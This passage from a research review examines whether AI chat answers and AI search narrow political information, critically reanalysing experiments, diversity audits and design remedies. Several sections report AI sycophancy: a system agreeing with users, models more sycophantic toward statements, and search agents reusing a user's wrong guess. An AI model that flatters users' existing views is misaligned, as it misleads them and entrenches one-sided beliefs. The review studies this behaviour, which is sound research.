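The answers accounted for 98% of the increase in shared information. The researchers counted an answer as consumed as soon as it appeared, and gave it the same weight as an opened article. Judging from the published totals, the answers averaged about 120 words and the articles more than 1,200. When the researchers counted each answer as half an article, shared information rose by about 35%. If an answer counted as a tenth of an article, in line with its length, the increase would be about 8%.

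A tenth is probably too low, because a summary conveys more information per word. Readers with AI answers spent 61 seconds longer on search pages in total, which is more than enough time to read the extra 126 words they saw on average. Many of them therefore probably read the answers, but the figure of 69% depends heavily on treating a paragraph as equal to an article.

The increase in the effective number of topics is also less certain than it looks. The researchers could calculate it only for readers with at least two articles or answers, who made up 61% of those who saw AI answers but only 30% of the others, so the comparison is no longer fully randomised. The increase was still 0.96 when they compared two randomly chosen items per reader, but one answer can combine five articles on different topics. Refitting the topic model with a different random starting point cut the increase to 0.32.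 When they counted only opened articles, individual readers' range of topics did not differ significantly between the groups.

Most importantly for selective exposure, the experiment measured topics, not viewpoints. Someone who reads three articles in favor of sanctuary cities could have the same score as someone who reads two in favor and one against. The score also rises if an answer about immigration cites an article about baseball. Lee and colleagues chose topics because ideological measures apply only to political content. They warn that summaries may favor particular accounts or obscure disagreement even when their coverage is broad.

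The newspaper also added answers to its results page rather than replacing the page with a chat. Readers could still choose from the full list, although the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points. About 14% of searches led to a click on a cited article, a far higher share than in the Pew data, perhaps because the cited articles were on a site these readers already used. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles each.

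In this experiment, AI answers didn't stop people from reading articles. On the open web, however, answers draw on many publishers, and a chat may not also show a list of results. The experiment didn't examine whether the answers changed the slant of people's searches.

### What people learn about politics

Other experiments have compared what people know after using chat or web search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports trials by the UK AI Security Institute and others with 2,858 people in total. In the main comparison, 584 people used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral and 563 used a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics, chosen at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, and the other two served as controls. Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true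 and half false, before and after their research.

Researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by about the same amount whether they used chat or search. The effect of research was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the estimated difference between chat and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chat users finished slightly faster, in an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

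The paper's case for equivalence is weaker than its title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they claim support for equivalence because their interval contains this whole range. Normally, the interval must fit inside the range. Their results are compatible with chat being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. A large difference in learning is unlikely, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

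In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned compared with the ordinary model. This seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which a system that agreed with users had a large effect on their queries, but that system had little effect on their attitudes. People looking up facts on an assigned topic may also have told the model too little about their own beliefs for it to support them.

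Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, report similar results from two nationally representative survey experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help and about as much as those who used Google. Those who engaged with ChatGPT directly also had a better understanding of what they had researched than Google users did. The comparison with the group without help shows that people learned from both tools and that the test was sensitive enough to detect it.

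These results count against the idea that chatbots generally leave people misinformed about politics. But the evidence comes from short sessions on a few topics, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* notes that the effects could change as new models come out.

### Learning more from one-sided questions

People can become better informed while asking one-sided questions, because true facts can all support the same side. Imagine a test with ten true statements about universal health care, five that support it and five that count against it. A supporter who knows two of each scores 4. After asking only about the benefits, they might know all five supporting facts and the same two opposing ones, for a score of 7. Another supporter who also starts with two of each but asks about both sides might learn two more supporting facts and one more opposing fact,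 and also score 7. Both gain three points, but the first now has a more lopsided picture.

One-sided questions about well-known false claims can also lead to corrections, as in the study of people who searched to confirm misinformation. A test of false beliefs would count this as an improvement, even though the question was one-sided.

The UK trials were also unlikely to reveal one-sided querying. The researchers assigned the topics, and participants had just rated a set of specific statements, so many probably looked those statements up. The paper doesn't report the slant of their questions.

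The trials measured political opinions, which also changed by similar amounts with chat and search. But the researchers tested for an average shift toward progressive or conservative views, not whether each person moved further toward their own side. If chat had made progressives more progressive and conservatives more conservative, the two changes could have cancelled out in the average.

The paper's measure of "extremism" doesn't solve this problem, because it counted only people whose opinion crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who moved from mild to complete agreement would not count, while someone who moved from mild agreement to mild disagreement would. (The researchers also put the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 at 3.5 instead of 4, so a neutral answer counted as agreement.)

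The same data could provide a better test. The true statements came from think tanks with different political leanings, and the researchers recorded each participant's opinions beforehand. They could therefore check whether participants mainly learned the facts that suited their own side, and whether chat users did so more than search users.

### How varied the answers are

Audits examine the answers directly, without studying users. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) report the least favorable result for chatbots in *What and Whose Knowledge*. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used software to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and group the claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic.

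The study measured diversity with Lee and colleagues' formula, but applied it to claims instead of topics. The Google pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Letting models retrieve web pages raised their diversity considerably, and newer models were generally more diverse than older ones. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and repeat the most common claims.

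The University of Copenhagen says in its news release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. In the paper, Google was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse. The true gap may be larger, because the web pages sampled covered a smaller share of what was available on Google than the 200 answers covered of what a model could produce.

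The gap matters less for any one person than for the public as a whole. The study compares everything a person could find with everything a model might write, but a person usually opens a few links or reads one answer, not 40 pages about K-pop or the answers to 200 versions of a question about it. A single answer could cover more than the three links someone would have opened, even if a million other people get nearly the same answer. The measure also counts false claims as diversity, so a model that makes more varied mistakes can score higher.

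In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems. For each query, they used software to list the main ideas in all the results and calculate the share each system covered. Google's top ten titles and previews covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. One AI answer therefore contained about as many of the main ideas as a page of Google results, though opening the links would have revealed more.

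The AI systems did worse when the query was vague or ambiguous. On the 10% of queries where the systems agreed least, Google covered 67% of the ideas, AI Overviews 55%, and a version of GPT-4o that chose whether to search 48%. The query "what is an example of inequality?", for example, could be about income, gender or mathematics. A list of links can include a page for each meaning, while a short answer may cover only one.

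AI search also uses different sources, but this doesn't necessarily make its answers broader. On average, 53% of the websites that AI Overviews consulted were not in Google's top ten results, yet the overviews didn't cover more ideas. One possible reason is that an answer's list of references can look more diverse than its text. When Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 queries to several systems, AI Overviews cited forums and social media but used less of their content, 22 percentage points below the average for cited sources. Wikipedia was both the most cited source and one of the most heavily used.

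Huang and colleagues also found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less common in GPT answers with web search, and 60% less common in AI Overviews, than in GPT answers without search. If an answer leaves out uncertainty, readers may not realise that there is another side to look for. Confident words such as "always" and "never" also became less common, by about 30% in GPT answers with search and 50% in AI Overviews, so the paper's claim that confident language stayed the same is not quite right. These comparisons were all between AI answers, so they don't show that chat answers contain less hedging than the web pages people would otherwise have read.

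### One answer in place of ten

A synthesised answer can contain the same ideas as a page of links but present disagreement differently. Kirsten and colleagues tested this with questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed. Across the AI systems, 55% of answers were yes, 19% were no and 26% were mixed. For Google, they classified each of the top ten results separately. All ten gave the same answer in only 16% of searches, so a person looking at the page of links would usually have seen some sign of disagreement.

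This comparison favors Google by design, because Google returns ten results that can disagree with each other, while the AI gives one answer. A mixed answer may present both sides more clearly than ten previews, of which most people look at only the first few. Some of the questions were also matters of fact, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, for which contradictory results are no advantage. For a contested policy, the more relevant figure is how often the AI answer was mixed, but the study doesn't report this separately for political questions.

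The AI answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a question after five minutes with the models' randomness set as low as possible, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system. One AI Overview said that Soria didn't border Navarre and, five minutes later, that it did. Two people with opposite views could therefore get different answers to the same question even if the system didn't tailor its answers to either. Auditors who ask each question only once could easily mistake these chance differences for bias.

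Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, found more partisan bias in Google News than in the news ChatGPT retrieved. But ChatGPT's news was also less relevant, and a less partisan article isn't much use if it doesn't address the question.

### Answers alike for everyone and answers that fit the user

AI answers could narrow what people see in two ways. Everyone might get the same answer, so that less common ideas disappear from view, or each person might get an answer that suits their existing opinion. Only the second is a form of echo chamber, and the first can even protect against it. If supporters and opponents of sanctuary cities read the same balanced summary, each side sees the other's arguments.

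The difference affects how to read the audits. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a policy each read six arguments. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What they read | Supporter | Opponent | Different arguments in total | Arguments that both read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links they choose with a mild preference | 4 for, 2 against | 2 for, 4 against | 8 | 4 |
| The same balanced answer | 3 for, 3 against | 3 for, 3 against | 6 | 6 |
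| The same one-sided answer | 6 for | 6 for | 6 | 6 |
| An answer that fits each of them | 6 for | 6 against | 12 | 0 |

Answers tailored to each user produce the most variety in total, although neither user sees an opposing argument. A measure that pools claims across many prompts, like the one Wright and colleagues used, would give these tailored answers the highest score. It would also score the balanced answer and the one-sided answer the same. Their result is good evidence that models repeat themselves, but it is little evidence of whether people see both sides.

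The overlap between readers is more informative, because it falls to zero when answers are tailored to each user. Lee and colleagues measured the overlap in topics among readers of *The Washington Post*, and it rose when readers saw AI answers. A direct test for echo chambers would instead count arguments for and against a policy. It would also need to record which side each argument supports, because overlap alone can't distinguish a balanced answer from a one-sided answer that everyone reads.

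Real systems probably do some of both, repeating the most common claims about a topic but choosing among them according to the question, as ChatGPT did when Leung and Urminsky entered opposite search terms. Most audits can't detect this, because they send every system the same questions and don't vary who is asking. Huang and colleagues use "answer bubble" to mean differences between systems, and state that they did not measure political slant or personalisation.

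*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) has a more suitable design. It compares the news sources that three models and Google News offer on 24 topics, and tests whether giving the models personal details about the user changes the results. This doesn't fully reproduce ordinary use, in which a chatbot may have much more information about someone than their age or gender.

In interviews for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *AI Chatbots for News* (2026), some people said they stayed with one chatbot because they had customised it and their long chat history helped it personalise its answers. Kirsten and colleagues used logged-out sessions, so their results describe what a user with no customisation or chat history would see.

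## Designs that try to broaden what people ask and read

Designers can try to correct a one-sided search by prompting users to think about their wording, rewriting the query, widening the answer, making the sources easier to see or having the assistant argue back. Most tests of these designs measured what people believed afterwards, and very few measured what they asked next.

### Asking users to correct themselves

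The simplest remedy would be for people to notice that their results are one-sided and search again. Leung and Urminsky tested this in Study 6, in which 130 people wrote their own search terms about caffeine and half of them then searched a second time. Prior beliefs correlated with final beliefs at 0.73 among people who searched twice and 0.58 among those who searched once. This difference could be chance (the reported p-value of 0.08 appears to be one-sided), but a helpful second search would be expected to lower the correlation, so searching again probably doesn't help much. Nobody told these participants to look for the other side, and a second query can easily be a reworded version of the first.

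In Study 7, the researchers assigned 431 participants to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. As a stronger hint, they also asked participants to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. When this question came at the end, the benefits group rated caffeine 1.67 points higher than the risks group (5.16 against 3.49). When it came before the search, the gap was 0.87 points (4.76 against 3.89). Asking the question before the search therefore cut the effect of the search term by about half, though the true reduction could be anywhere from about 15% to 80%.

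A reduction of half is a better result than Urminsky suggested when he told Chicago Booth Review that making people more aware "didn't seem to work very well". It's less clear that the reduction would carry over to ordinary searches, because participants learned from the question that the search term had an opposite, which people would normally have to notice for themselves. Some participants may also have guessed from the question what the study was about and given more moderate ratings as a result.

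*MetaCues* (2026) tested reminders inside a chat tool that were meant to make people engage more critically with AI answers. Among 146 participants, the reminders did not significantly change how many sources people clicked or how many words they wrote per query. Sharma and colleagues review older designs, some of which showed agreeable articles first, while others highlighted the expertise behind an opposing article or its common ground with the reader. These designs generally increased the diversity of what people read, but often only for people already open to other views.

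### Rewriting the query

Software can broaden a query even if the user never notices that it was one-sided. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons" and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction", but it didn't do this consistently. When Leung and Urminsky tested it with 296 people on the topic of caffeine, the narrow search effect was still there. Urminsky said in the interview that the effect disappeared on topics where Bing did rewrite the query. That is what one would expect, but he gave no figures, and the paper's Bing study covers only caffeine.

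Chat systems now routinely write their own search queries, so developers could fairly easily add a step that broadens them. Without that step, the system's queries can make selective exposure worse, as they did when two GPT models included the user's wrong guess in most of their searches.

A different kind of rewriting aims to reduce sycophancy. Because models are more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, Dubois and colleagues had a model rewrite each statement as a question. In one version, the same model then answered the question. In another, it passed only the question to a second model, which answered it. The table compares these methods with simpler ones, based on the published estimates.

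| Method | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" | By a factor of 1.3 |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | By a factor of 1.9 |
| Turning the statement into a question, one model | By a factor of 2.6 |
| Turning the statement into a question, two models | By a factor of 5.4 |

The version with two models probably worked best because the model that answered never received the user's opinion. Leaving out the opinion can also leave out useful information about the user's situation.

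No human users took part in these tests, and models graded the answers, so the results don't show whether readers would end up with a more balanced view. Turning statements into questions also has no effect on queries that are already questions, such as "What are the benefits of sanctuary cities?" or the complaint that ends by asking why the writer's taxes should pay off other people's student loans. These need the kind of rewriting Bing did, which changes what the query asks for as well as its grammar.

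Developers can also instruct a model to look for opposing evidence. Xiao and Yu tried two such instructions on search agents that had received a wrong guess from the user. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen.

The results varied a lot by model. Instructing Qwen3-Next to search for opposing evidence raised its accuracy by 23 percentage points, while instructing it to open sources for each candidate barely changed its accuracy. The instruction to search for opposing evidence raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, even though GLM-5 opened such evidence hardly any more often. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. MiniMax's errors had mostly occurred after it opened the evidence, so having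 it find more didn't address the problem.

### Broadening the answer

In Studies 8 and 9, Leung and Urminsky changed the search results people saw rather than their queries. Study 8a used a custom search engine to show 333 people Google results about caffeine for either their own search term, its health benefits, its risks, or both benefits and risks. People who saw results about benefits had the most positive beliefs afterwards, followed by those who saw results about both. People who saw results about risks or results for their own terms had the most negative beliefs. On this topic, people's own searches apparently returned mostly negative information.

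The table shows the other three studies. Higher numbers mean more positive beliefs, and the effect sizes come from the published test statistics.

| Study | Topic and tool | People | Usual or narrow results | Broader results | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b | Age and thinking abilities, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| 9a | Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
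| 9b | Age and thinking abilities, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

In Study 9a, the broader list alternated between results for the person's own search term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Even this partial broadening changed people's beliefs, though the effect was only just significant (p = 0.036).

Study 9b is the most relevant to chat search. Participants wrote a query about how age affects mental abilities, and a chatbot built on ChatGPT answered it in about 250 words. The narrow version of the chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, in bullet points. The broad version was instructed to give a balanced viewpoint with pros and cons, multiple perspectives and additional details. The versions therefore differed in format as well as breadth, and only the narrow one was instructed to be accurate.

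People rated the two chatbots' answers about equally useful and relevant. With 793 participants, the study would probably have detected a moderate or large difference. This is good evidence that people don't mind a broader answer to this kind of question. But each person saw only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with, and they didn't know that the researchers had adjusted its breadth.

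### What a change in average belief can show

Study 9b shows that broad answers lead to different beliefs, but it didn't measure whether those beliefs are more accurate. An instruction to list pros and cons leads a model to include positive effects of ageing, regardless of how strong the evidence for them is. If thinking abilities mostly decline with age, the broad answer may have made people's beliefs less accurate.

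An average also doesn't show whether people with different views moved closer together. Here are two people with invented beliefs on a seven-point scale:

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a narrow answer | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| After a broad answer that raises both | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3 |
| After a broad answer that brings them together | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

A remedy for one-sided searching should produce the pattern in the last row, which a comparison of averages would miss. In Study 4, a broad search term weakened the link between prior and later beliefs. This is better evidence of the pattern than the published results of Studies 8 and 9, which compare only averages after the search.

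Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a different standard for judging whether a change in belief is good. They compare the change with what happens in a deliberative poll, where a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. People can agree that this process is fair without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

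Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinion in the policy group tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The travel group showed no sign of this pattern.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls, but did not change significantly after the conversations with models (+0.03). Overall, opinions became slightly more spread out after those conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. So a chatbot can move average opinion much as deliberation does without bringing the two sides closer. The models had no special instruction to broaden the discussion, so a version told to cover both sides might narrow the gap.

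A task with a right answer would test judgement more directly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which an AI agent gives each group number triplets that fit the participant's guess about the rule, contradict it or are random. Researchers can count how many people find the rule, instead of only checking whether their beliefs changed. The same approach could work for searches about health or crime statistics, though not for questions that are mostly about values.

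### Making sources easier to see

Links to sources made no difference to people's queries in the 2024 comparison, and few people opened them. The links may have been too easy to ignore. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) tested four ways of displaying sources. They had 394 Americans use a chatbot to research a debated policy and write an essay. The chatbot showed its sources in a collapsible list, in cards that appeared when the user hovered over a citation, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar next to the matching text. A fifth version showed no sources.

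People moved their pointer over the sources much more often when the details were always visible, an average of 26.7 times with the list below the answer and 24.0 with the sidebar, compared with 3.8 with the collapsible list and 5.2 with the hover cards. Some of this difference may just be the pointer crossing a larger target. In every version, most people never clicked through to a source. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with the hover cards, which already showed a snippet of the source, to 0.85 with the collapsible list.

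The number and length of people's prompts did not differ significantly between versions. He and Liu have not yet analysed the content of the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether visible sources led people to ask less one-sided questions.

They also report that visible sources reduced how much people felt they had learned, unless there were many citations. In their statistical model, the effect turns positive at about 25 citations for both the sidebar and the list below the answer. If the model counts citations from zero, as the paper's description suggests, the negative effect the paper highlights is for a source display with no citations in it. The typical effect depends on how many citations people usually saw, which the paper doesn't report.

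The sidebar also increased people's agreement with the claims they were researching, compared with showing no sources. He and Liu suggest that constantly displaying sources makes an answer more persuasive. If so, the display would make a one-sided answer more persuasive by as much as it would a balanced one.

Telling people which side each source is on may help more. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used software to label web search results on topics such as school uniforms as in favour, against or neutral. In a study of 203 people, the labels led to more diverse clicks, but there was no evidence that they systematically changed opinions. A chat system could similarly state that five of an answer's six sources support a policy, which would show users what was missing without their having to open any links.

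### Disagreement with evidence

In the 2024 research, a chat system that opposed users' views did not make their questions less one-sided. But an AI that disagrees can change people's minds about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined why in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 people. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued against it, responding to those reasons. The table shows the average fall in confidence in the first experiment, in which the researchers changed one feature at a time.

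| Version of the dialogue | Fall in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one, so the facts clearly mattered most. A debate format or an open attempt to persuade could still make a moderate difference, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. In the second experiment, confidence fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

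These results are compatible with the failure of the opposing search system, partly because Costello and colleagues measured confidence in a claim, while the 2024 result is about the questions people asked. Someone can accept a good counterargument and still ask their next question from their own point of view.

The people in the conspiracy experiments also didn't have to ask for opposing evidence. They gave their reasons for believing the theory, and the model addressed those reasons. Even a single tailored message, without a conversation, lowered confidence in the theory by 11.8 points. The opposing search system, by contrast, only answered what people asked. If this difference matters, the expressive messages that make chat queries more one-sided could also be useful, because they contain the reasons the model needs to address.

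The type of belief probably matters too. Many popular conspiracy theories make factual claims that strong evidence contradicts, but facts alone cannot settle whether the government should provide universal health care. Even when the evidence supported the model's arguments, most believers stayed above the midpoint of the scale. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above it ended below it.

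*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and Demberg, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in which detailed answers given with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident answers led fewer people to switch sides. An assistant that presents opposing evidence might therefore be more effective if it sounds fairly sure rather than completely certain.

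### The costs of breadth

Broader answers can include material the reader doesn't need. Leung and Urminsky give the example of someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours and also gets its height. Even relevant material takes up space. A 250-word answer that gives equal room to two sides has 125 words for each, so someone who already knows one side well learns less about the other.

False balance is a more serious problem. A list of pros and cons suggests that both sides have a comparable case, which is reasonable for nuclear energy but not for the claim that vaccines cause autism. An answer could instead give each side space according to the strength of its evidence. But then the developer or the model has to judge how strong the evidence is, and people disagree about that on many political questions.

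Broadening can also expose people to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen. Leung and Urminsky mention the false claims about where Barack Obama was born. With broader results, someone who searches for those claims would also see accurate information, but someone who asks a neutral question might come across the claims for the first time. For claims like these, the conspiracy experiments suggest that specific counterevidence works better than a wider range of views.

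Some users have a good reason to want a one-sided answer, such as preparing for a debate. A system that silently rewrites their query steers them toward something they didn't ask for. It could mostly avoid this by answering the question first and then adding the other side in more than a brief caveat. It could also tell users what it has added. This may not make the addition much less effective, since telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect of the conspiracy dialogues.

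Another option is to let users choose a broader search. In a survey of 101 people by Leung and Urminsky, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. Saying so in a survey is easy, though, and the people who would press the button might mostly be those already open to other views.
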